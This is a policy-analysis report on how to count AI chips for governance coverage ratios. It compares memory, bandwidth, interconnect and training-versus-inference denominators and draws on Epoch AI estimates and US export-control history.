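For one user, the H20 server is about 20% faster than the H100 server. But companies usually serve many users at once, and a single pass over the weights can produce one token for each of them. Total output grows with the number of users until the chips reach their arithmetic limit, at about 37 users on the H20s and almost 300 on the H100s. The H100 server's total output overtakes the H20 server's at around 45 users. Long conversations make the comparison more favorable to the H20, because the chips must also read each user's stored working data for every token.

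Capacity can matter more than speed. A model with 700 billion parameters at one byte each would fit on the H20 server but not on the H100 server.

Memory is no longer the better measure for processing a prompt, as the last row of the table shows. The chips process the prompt's tokens together, so they do far more arithmetic per byte read from memory, and the H100s finish almost seven times faster. Training also processes many tokens at once, so a denominator based on memory is better for measuring who can run models for users than who can train them.

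### Gigabytes, bandwidth and yearly output

"Counting memory" can mean adding up the gigabytes installed, the bandwidth installed or the gigabytes that factories produce in a year. Installed gigabytes and bandwidth can change by very different amounts from one product to the next. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) reports that HBM4, the newest generation, has twice as many data connections per stack as its predecessor. Nvidia's Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes as the B300 but almost three times the bandwidth.

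The next table gives each chip's value as a multiple of an H100's.

| Chip | Arithmetic (8-bit or TPP) | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.8 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. That equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s. Epoch AI reported that the total was growing 4.1-fold a year and called it a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

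Epoch AI estimates total memory bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. Because the sales data combine the H100 and H200, it modeled how quickly the H200 replaced the H100, using six clues such as an implied total of about 2 million H200s. Its range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second reflects only the choice among versions of each chip. Like the chip count, the total includes retired and uninstalled chips.

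The same figure allows a rough estimate of installed memory capacity. Nvidia's H100, H200, H20 and B300 have between 24 and 36 gigabytes of HBM for each terabyte per second of bandwidth. If that ratio holds for other designers' chips, the world's AI chips contain about 1.7 to 2.5 billion gigabytes of HBM.

### Checking the total at the factory

Measuring yearly output is appealing because very few companies make HBM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of it, and China's CXMT has begun to produce some. SK hynix cites estimates that it accounted for 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025. Production records from the three main companies would therefore cover almost all the HBM in chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, including chips whose designers publish no sales figures.

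Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so an HBM total is easier to interpret than a total for ordinary memory. Makers also had little unsold HBM. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, SK hynix reportedly sold its whole 2026 output in advance.

For now, outsiders have to estimate the total from company accounts. Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in the quarter to August 2025, so a 20% market share would imply worldwide sales of almost $10 billion, and a 25% share less than $8 billion. The shares come from a market-research firm and may be wrong. Epoch AI adjusts the quarterly results to match published annual totals, which it trusts more.

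Those annual totals agree closely in dollars. For 2025, Micron gave $35 billion and Goldman Sachs gave $36 billion. SK hynix's January 2026 market outlook, as reported in *SK하이닉스 “올해 HBM3E·HBM4 두 세대 라인업 독보적 입지 확립”* (Seo, 2026), gives $34.6 billion for 2025 and $54.6 billion for 2026.

Converting dollars to gigabytes widens the spread, because Epoch AI gives a typical price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte.

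| Year | HBM sales | Gigabytes at $10–20 each | Gigabytes at $15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $34.6–36 billion | 1.7–3.6 billion | About 2.3 billion |
| 2026 | $54.6 billion | 2.7–5.5 billion | About 3.6 billion |

TrendForce forecast in May 2025 that shipments in 2026 would exceed 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion gigabytes, which fits the middle of the range. Sales in dollars are a poor substitute for gigabytes over longer periods. TrendForce expected HBM4 to cost at least 30% more, so a switch to it would raise dollar sales even if makers produced no more memory.

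Public figures for high-bandwidth memory sales and for the memory in shipped AI chips don't yet match. Sales in 2024 and 2025 came to about $53 billion, which would buy 2.7 billion gigabytes even at $20 per gigabyte. All the AI chips shipped since 2022 contain only 1.7 to 2.5 billion gigabytes. Part of the difference is memory that was not in any chip that had been sold. Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and had written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in April, which together contained about 160 million gigabytes. Other memory stacks were in half-finished chips, in Chinese stockpiles or in packages that failed in assembly. It is impossible to tell whether these explain the whole difference without the makers' records.

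An inspector with access to those records could count much more accurately, but small errors would still matter. Five percent of TrendForce's 2026 figure is about 190 million gigabytes, enough for 650,000 B300s. Production records also don't show where a finished chip is or who uses it, so an inspector could use them to check whether a register of chips is complete, but not as a substitute for the register.

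### Huawei's memory supply

Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. It compared the memory available to Huawei from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, with the memory available to Nvidia. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

"Usable" refers to memory that ends up in working chips. Epoch AI starts with the wafers that manufacturers devote to HBM, then subtracts the losses from turning wafers into stacks and building the stacks into finished chips. A gigabyte of slow HBM counts as much as a gigabyte of fast HBM.

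The ratio of 73 can be checked against Epoch AI's production estimates. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at 288 gigabytes each, contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT and XMC supply enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 23 million gigabytes if these are the 96-gigabyte version, as Epoch AI assumes, rather than the 144-gigabyte one. Nvidia's total is about 74 times as large.

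Chinese-made HBM is only a small part of the memory Huawei uses this year, however. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for its other sources changes the ratio considerably:

| Memory counted for Huawei in 2026 | Gigabytes | Nvidia's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM | 23 million | 74 |
| Plus HBM smuggled in 2026 | 31 million | 55 |
| Plus stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 86 million | 20 |
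| Plus the non-HBM memory in the Ascend 950PR | 182 million | 9 |

The first row is the best guide to what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, and the third is closer to the amount of HBM in what Huawei actually produces. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

The first row also depends on assumptions about timing. CXMT is expanding from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, the 73-fold gap would be about 18-fold.

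Nvidia's chips can do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026. Epoch AI expects about 9 times as much in 2028, which would give Huawei a second large handicap besides memory. Multiplying these ratios by the gap in memory gives the gap in total arithmetic output, which is nearly 200-fold in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100-fold in 2028 (11 × 9).

The choice of unit therefore starts to affect measured coverage. Suppose again that a mechanism covers all of Nvidia's output and none of Huawei's, and that Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

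| Unit | Nvidia's multiple, 2026 | Nvidia's multiple, 2028 | Coverage share, 2026 | Coverage share, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About 200 | About 100 | 99.5% | 99% |
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 | 98.6% | 92% |
| Memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 | 98.6% | 97% |

The uncovered share grows about sixfold in two years when measured in gigabytes of memory, but only doubles when measured by arithmetic capacity. The bandwidth figure is probably the fairest guide to how much text the two companies' chips could generate, since it adjusts for Huawei's slower memory.

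The 2028 figures depend heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished designing. Early reports said the chip would have a terabyte of HBM. Because memory is scarce, Nvidia is now reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. If Nvidia sold only the 192-gigabyte version in 2028, its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte would be about 12-fold instead of 9-fold. The computing power that comes with each gigabyte of HBM therefore varies, even within one company's products.

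### Chips that memory misjudges

The H20 gains the most when compute is measured by memory instead of arithmetic. The 1.5 million H20s in Epoch AI's sales database equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic but 1.8 million in memory capacity or bandwidth. Their share of the world's stock at the end of 2025 rises from about 1% to more than 8%. The uncovered share also rises for any mechanism that doesn't reach chips in China.

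Whether the memory figure is misleading depends on what it is used for. H20s are good at generating text, which a count in H100-equivalents doesn't show. For frontier training, however, the memory figure seriously overstates their capacity, because 1.8 million H100s could do about eight times as much arithmetic as all the H20s.

The Ascend 950PR has the opposite problem, because an HBM count gives it zero weight even though it makes up half of Huawei's 2026 units and 43% of their rated arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks its 128 gigabytes of memory are probably close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops. Its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is half that of the older 910C, but Huawei intends the chip for processing prompts, where low bandwidth matters less.

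Some accelerators use graphics memory, the type found in gaming cards, instead of HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell has about the same bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic speed as the 950PR, so it too counts as roughly half an H100 by TPP and as zero by HBM. Epoch AI suspects that US laboratories may already use it to process prompts.

A few companies put fast memory on the processor itself instead of using separate memory stacks. Cerebras rates its WSE-3, a processor the size of a dinner plate, at 44 gigabytes of memory and 21,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That is about half the memory of an H100 but more than 6,000 times the bandwidth. Such chips would dominate any bandwidth total that included them, since 3,500 WSE-3s would have more bandwidth than all the HBM chips shipped since 2022 combined. Epoch AI's bandwidth estimate leaves out Cerebras and Groq, another maker of such chips.

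Counting all external memory, not just HBM, would add the 950PR and the RTX Pro 6000, each with about half an H100's bandwidth. But the count could no longer be checked at the factory, because LPDDR and graphics memory also go into huge numbers of phones, laptops and gaming cards. Chips that rely on on-chip memory are easier to count separately, by arithmetic throughput.

### Export controls on memory

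The US has controlled exports of HBM since December 2024, so a governance mechanism can cover memory before it becomes part of a chip. The Commerce Department's rule requires a license to send China HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack's area. This threshold was low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. Each of the B300's eight stacks supplies about 1,000 gigabytes per second from roughly 121 square millimeters, or more than 8 per square millimeter. The rule also applies to HBM that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea, because their factories depend on US technology.

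The rule restricted new sales but did not affect the memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the deadline. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. They acquired about 13 million stacks over the last months of the year. At 16 gigabytes per stack, that is 208 million gigabytes, nine times what Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026.

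The rush was visible in the world production total. In the last quarter of 2024, the chips of the four largest US designers accounted for only about 64% of HBM supply by value, leaving an unexplained remainder of about $2.65 billion. The remainder fell to 15% of supply in the next quarter, after the rule took effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that such remainders also include unused capacity and errors in the model, but here the timing and the reported shipments both point to stockpiling.

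The rule also had a gap because it covered only loose stacks. Memory already packaged with a processor fell under separate chip rules, which still allowed the H20. The roughly 540,000 H20s Nvidia sold in 2025 contained about 52 million gigabytes of HBM, more than twice Huawei's supply from Chinese makers in 2026. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened its chip rules later that year.

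The HBM rule has very high coverage at the subject level when measured by output. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. That is 73 times what Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so Huawei's supply from them is about 0.7% of the world total. Adding what those makers sell to other Chinese companies brings their share to 0.9%, so the rule applies to about 99% of new HBM. For 2028, with Nvidia taking 44%, the same calculation puts the Chinese makers' share at nearly 6% and the rule's coverage at about 94%. A smuggled Samsung stack still counts as covered at this level, as smuggled chips do.

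## Counting only chips with scale-up interconnect

Arithmetic speed and memory describe a single chip, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together. A narrower denominator therefore counts only chips with a scale-up interconnect, such as NVLink. The reasoning is that a chip without fast links can run a model or train a small one but adds little to a frontier run.

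### The cost of a slow link

Each layer of a language model consists mostly of large tables of weights. When engineers split a layer across eight chips, each chip holds an eighth of every table and computes only a partial sum for each token. The next stage needs the full sums, so the chips have to add their partial sums together before any of them can continue. In the standard method, the chips do this twice per layer.

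A worked example shows how long the exchange takes. Take a model with 80 layers in which 8,192 numbers represent each token as it passes between layers (the model's width). A layer of this width has about 805 million weights. Eight H100s process 8,192 tokens at once:

- The arithmetic for one layer is 2 × 805 million × 8,192, or 1.3 × 10^13 operations. At 700 trillion operations per second per chip, which H100s achieve on large matrices, it takes 2.4 milliseconds.
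- One set of results is 8,192 × 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, or 134 megabytes. To add up eight such sets and share the total, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount. Two exchanges per layer make 470 megabytes.

An H100's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction (900 in total), compared with 64 in each direction for PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a server. The last column below covers a whole training step, including the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights. The backward pass does twice the arithmetic of the forward pass but exchanges about the same amount of data.

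| Link | Gigabytes per second, each way | Exchange time per layer, forward pass | Time spent computing, whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 | 1.0 ms | 77% |
| H800 NVLink (reduced for China) | 200 | 2.3 ms | 60% |
| PCIe | 64 | 7.3 ms | 33% |
| Scale-out network | 50 | 9.4 ms | 27% |

On these figures, the PCIe server trains about 42% as fast as the NVLink server. The table assumes that chips never compute and exchange data at the same time. If they overlapped the two perfectly, NVLink would cause no delay, but the PCIe chips would still sit idle about half the time.

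The number of tokens cancels out of the comparison. For the forward pass,

exchange time ÷ arithmetic time = (n − 1) × C ÷ (3 × h × B)

where n is the number of chips sharing a layer, C is the operations per second that each one achieves, h is the model's width, and B is the bandwidth in each direction. Wider models suffer less from slow links, and faster chips suffer more. No single bandwidth threshold is therefore right for every chip and every model.

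### Scale-up systems and their sizes

For several years the usual scale-up group was a server with eight GPUs. Most H100s and H200s sit in such servers, as do H20s. Blackwell chips come mostly in the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. In the B300 version, according to Epoch AI, all 72 chips can simultaneously send 900 gigabytes per second each to the others. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack.

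A Google TPU has direct links only to its neighbors, so data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. Pods of the smaller TPU models have 256 chips, and a full TPU v7 pod has 9,216. Amazon puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and can join four servers into a group of 64 chips.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spans 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second, and all of them can do so at once, as in the NVL72. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was due in the last quarter of 2026 with up to 8,192 chips.

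| System | Chips in a group | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Trainium2, four servers joined | 64 | 0.66 | 42 |
| NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 2.5 | 180 |
| CloudMatrix 384 with Ascend 910Cs | 384 | 0.79 | 303 |
| NVL72 with Rubins | 72 | 8.8 | 634 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 0.51 | 4,200 |
| TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | 2.3 | 21,500 |

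A larger group of chips is not always more useful. By the formula above, splitting each layer of the example model across all 72 chips of a B300 rack would leave the chips computing only about a fifth of the time. Large groups help more with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer experts to store and run.

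Epoch AI also warns against directly comparing the chip counts of 72 and 8,192. The SuperPoD groups 64 chips into each rack, 16 racks into each pod, and eight pods into the full system, and traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Each chip is rated to send data into the network at 1 terabyte per second, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge the whole system's performance.

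### A yes-or-no filter and a filter by group size

The simplest filter counts every chip that has a scale-up link. A stricter one counts only chips in linked groups above some minimum size, because eight tightly linked chips are still a small unit. The two filters can give very different totals.

The next table applies both of these to the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales database, for Nvidia, Google and Huawei only. It assumes that every Blackwell chip is in an NVL72 and every 910C is in a CloudMatrix, so the figures for larger groups are upper limits. If Huawei's 2025 output consisted only of 910Bs and 910Cs, it included about 580,000 910Cs, equivalent to roughly 460,000 H100s. The first row is slightly too high because it includes a few chips without links. The last column shows coverage for a hypothetical mechanism present in every Nvidia chip and no others.

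| Chips counted | Nvidia, millions of H100e | Google | Huawei | Total | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any scale-up link | 11.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 75% |
| Groups of at least 64 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 64% |
| Groups of at least 100 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0% |

Raising the minimum group size from 64 chips to 100 removes everything Nvidia sold but keeps Huawei's 910Cs, so Huawei's share of the remaining total rises from about 5% to 13%. Huawei built large groups to make up for weak chips, so a filter based on the number of chips per group favors its systems.

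Setting the minimum in H100-equivalents is fairer, but the result still depends on the exact figure. A minimum of 100 would include both the B300 rack and the CloudMatrix, while 200 would include only the CloudMatrix. Nvidia's Rubin racks would meet either minimum. The yes-or-no filter is the better default because it doesn't depend on a cutoff, and analysts can report group sizes alongside it.

### What the filter removes

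A yes-or-no filter for scale-up interconnect excludes gaming GPUs, data-center cards that connect only through PCIe, and cheaper accelerators such as Nvidia's L40. It keeps the H20, whose scale-up links are as fast as the H100's.

Epoch AI does not estimate L40 sales but cites an analyst's forecast of $2 to $3 billion for 2023. At an assumed $8,000 each, that would be 250,000 to 375,000 cards. The L40 and the faster L40S count as roughly 0.18 and 0.37 H100s, so the total would be between 46,000 and 139,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's method converts the same revenue into about 65,000 to 98,000 H100s, which pass the interconnect filter even though the actual L40 and L40S cards would not.

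The number of PCIe H100s is harder to estimate because no source separates them from the versions in eight-chip servers. If one in ten of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s were PCIe cards, the filter would remove up to 430,000 H100-equivalents. NVLink bridges join some of these cards in pairs, so the filter needs a rule on whether a pair counts as a group.

Excluding both kinds of card would remove at most about 570,000 of the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026. From a starting point of 90%, coverage would rise to 91.7% if none of the removed cards were covered, or fall to 89.8% if all of them were. The effect is much larger if the original denominator includes gaming GPUs. Under the middle estimate of their number, removing them raises coverage from 76% to 90%.

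A yes-or-no filter for scale-up interconnect therefore hardly changes the coverage share among data-center chips. It would matter more for a mechanism aimed at one form of chip, such as a lock built into NVLink switches.

### Missing data on form factors

Nvidia doesn't break down its sales by server type. Epoch AI calls the NVL72 the overwhelmingly popular form of Blackwell but gives no percentage. It uses the prices and ratings of rack systems for all Blackwell chips. The number of Huawei 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems rather than ordinary servers isn't public. Amazon doesn't say how many of its Trainium2 chips are in groups of 64.

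Production records for NVLink switch chips could fill part of the gap for Nvidia. An eight-GPU H100 server contains four of these chips and an NVL72 contains 18, so the records would give an upper limit on the number of GPUs in each kind of system. This wouldn't work for TPUs, which link to one another directly.

A sales record also shows only how a chip was configured when it left the factory. An owner can later take an NVLink server out of a cluster, or install it without ever connecting it to a larger network.

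### The bandwidth test in US export rules

US export controls once used an interconnect filter. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both 4,800 on a performance measure nearly identical to TPP and 600 gigabytes per second of total data transfer to other chips. The A100 scored 4,992 and had 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, so it narrowly met both thresholds.

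Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800, its version of the A100 for China, had 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth instead of 600, and the H800 had 400 instead of the H100's 900. As Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out, the restrictions limited supercomputers and large deployments but not the performance of the processors. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips brought in about 20% of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue through late 2023.

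The reduced links slow training fairly little. In the worked example, a group of H800s trains about 22% more slowly than a group of H100s if communication and arithmetic never overlap, and no more slowly if they overlap perfectly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers avoided splitting individual weight tables across chips, the kind of split that needs the fastest links.

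By October 2023 the US government had concluded that the test was not working. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency dropped the transfer-rate threshold and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own. (One reply to a commenter in the same document states that the agency is keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds contain no such test, and a summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists "interconnect bandwidth" as removed.)

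The new rule also controlled data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of the restricted ones. CSET notes that links still mattered in one way, because lower-performing chips escaped control if their makers did not design or market them for data centers, and a high-bandwidth connection socket could count as evidence that a chip was designed for data centers.

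Nvidia then made the opposite trade-off with the H20, which kept the H100's full NVLink bandwidth but had a TPP of only 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. Its performance density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 that would have brought it under control anyway. Within two years, Nvidia had sold China chips with reduced interconnect bandwidth, followed by chips with reduced processing speed. Designers have an obvious way around any mechanism or denominator that tests only one of these properties.

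### The 2026 draft rule on clustering

A draft US rule reported in March 2026 would have restricted links between chips in a different way. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have been exempted from licensing if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient ran software that prevented them from joining others in a cluster. Installations of up to 100,000 chips would have required assurances between governments, and those of up to 200,000 might have faced inspections. For still larger installations, officials were considering requiring security guarantees or foreign investment in US data centers.

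Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. For most countries, the exemption would therefore have given small buyers partial relief from a new requirement rather than loosening existing controls.

The draft never took effect. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a government website listed it as withdrawn on March 13, without explanation. Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the draft's title as "AI Action Plan Implementation".

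A rule of this kind would create an accounting problem, because the same software could change either the numerator or the denominator of the coverage ratio. For example, a stock of 10 million equal chips might include 6 million covered by another mechanism and 1 million more with the clustering lock. If the locked chips count as covered, the share is 70%. If they leave the denominator because they can't join a large run, the share is 67%. If owners can remove the software, neither treatment is justified, and the share stays at 60%.

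The remote-access rule that Commerce issued in November 2026 measures performance across sites instead of link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s or fewer than three racks of B300s.

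That total can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to work as one. Twenty linked sites that each gave a Chinese company access to 40 H100s would together exceed it, although each site alone would be far below it.

### Training with less communication

The main objection to the filter is that training may come to depend less on fast links. In low-communication methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups average their changes after many steps instead of after every step. Training runs over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, have used this approach, though far below frontier scale.

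Companies are also joining large sites together. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta would work with another in Wisconsin as one system. Epoch AI concluded in a 2025 analysis of decentralized training that a 10-gigawatt training run would be feasible across about two dozen sites, linked by a network thousands of kilometers long. This is weaker evidence than a completed run, but the plan doesn't depend on an unproven chip.

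These designs, however, move only the less frequent exchanges onto slow links. Ten gigawatts across 24 sites is about 420 megawatts per site. At an assumed 2 kilowatts per B300, including cooling, each site would have around 200,000 chips in roughly 2,900 racks. Every rack would have NVLink, so all of those chips would pass the filter. The B200s that Covenant-72B's participants are expected to use would also pass, since they normally sit in servers with NVLink.

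The delay in sending data over long distances supports the reply for models whose layers are split across chips. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometers through optical fiber. In the worked example, a layer needs 2.4 milliseconds of arithmetic and two exchanges between chips in the forward pass. If the chips sharing a layer were 4,000 kilometers apart, they would wait at least 40 milliseconds for every 2.4 milliseconds of arithmetic, and adding fibers would not shorten the delay. Averaging between whole copies of a model happens far less often, so the same delay hardly matters there.

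The reply is weaker for models split by pipeline parallelism, where each chip holds several complete layers and passes its results to the next chip. With ten layers per chip, a chip in the worked example computes for about 188 milliseconds and then takes 2.1 milliseconds to send one set of results over PCIe, so the slow link adds only about 1% to the time.

The Pluralis-8B training run split a model across machines connected over the internet, which shows that doing so doesn't always require a scale-up link. The run was small and relied mostly on the organizer's own hardware, so it is limited evidence about frontier training.

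Memory limits how large a model pipelines can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with a trillion parameters in 100 layers takes about 160 gigabytes per layer, twice what an H100 holds. Engineers can spread part of this data over copies of the model, but that adds communication. Pipelines also leave chips idle at the start and end of each batch. These drawbacks make chips with fast links much more attractive to anyone who can get them, but an evader may have to use whatever chips are available.

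The chips that the filter removes could still matter. If there really are 430,000 PCIe versions of the H100, each rated at 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, then at 20% utilization they could together perform about 5.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. To do this, one party would have to gather them all and make a very large pipeline work, which nobody has demonstrated with such cards. Even so, a coverage share based on this filter should come with a separate total for the data-center chips it leaves out.

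## Separating training compute from inference compute

Almost all data-center AI chips have the fast links that training needs, but most are used mainly for other work. A coverage share meant to describe control over training could therefore exclude chips used only for inference. Analysts can classify a chip by what its maker designed it for, what it is running now, or what its operator could switch it to within a few weeks.

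Estimates of training compute can differ a lot depending on which chips we count. Suppose a company has 100,000 equally powerful chips, 20,000 designed for inference and 80,000 general-purpose. Of the general-purpose chips, 30,000 are training a model and 50,000 are answering customers' requests, including 10,000 at small sites with slow connections. The company's training compute is 80,000 chips if we count all the general-purpose ones, 30,000 if we count only those now training, and 70,000 if we add those it could switch to training within weeks, which excludes the 10,000 at small sites.

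Chips used for inference could be diverted to a forbidden training run. By the estimates below, OpenAI was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. If they could all work together at 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in four and a half days. A run the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about three weeks, so it could start and finish between monthly inspections without inspectors ever seeing anything but inference.

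Switchable compute is also the hardest to measure. Sales records show what a chip was designed for, and a developer's logs show what it is running, but neither shows whether it could join a training run. That depends on the network at its site, the available software, who controls it under the rental contract, and how many customers the operator is willing to cut off. The amount of switchable compute also rises with the time allowed for switching, since an operator can install better network equipment in a few months.

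### Switching in practice

Some operators already switch chips between the two uses every day. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was running its models on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Most of them served users, although Trainium2 is named for training. Anthropic used some of the chips for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. If OpenAI used its inference chips to train models for eight hours every night, it would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 67 days without interrupting daytime service.

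A whole site can also change its use. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, built Colossus 1 as a training cluster. In May 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent the site to Anthropic, which planned to use it mainly to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the mixture of chip types made the site inefficient for training. That is an obstacle to switching it back, but probably a modest one, because an operator could leave the Blackwell chips out of training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts only 30,000 Blackwells there, compared with 200,000 Hopper chips.

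Contracts can prevent a developer from moving chips from inference to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, and the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that such inference took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its customers may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The cloud companies could still move these chips to research, and a government able to give them orders could make them do so.

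### Compute used by five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large US developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates combine research, training and inference, and include both rented and owned chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while Google's and Meta's laboratories use only some of the chips their parent companies own.

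| Developer | H100-equivalents, millions | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity according to an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of the Colossus sites |
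| Total | 6.13 | | |

The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity is among the best supported. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts into H100 equivalents. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of Blackwell chips equals about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's mix of chips averages roughly 890 H100 equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. A separate calculation from its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar total of 1.64 million.

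Google DeepMind's figure involves much more guesswork. Epoch AI starts from about 5 million H100-equivalents owned by Google, assumes 69% are installed and running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which includes some of DeepMind's work. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

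Anthropic's figure depends on an estimate in a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for investors. The table puts Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic added capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Amazon's Indiana campus supports a high figure, since Epoch AI estimates that it alone held 470,000 H100-equivalents, presumably for Anthropic.

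The total of 6.13 million is about 31% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 26% to 37%. The figure for SpaceXAI differs slightly between sources, at 635,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's documentation and 615,000 in the announcement.

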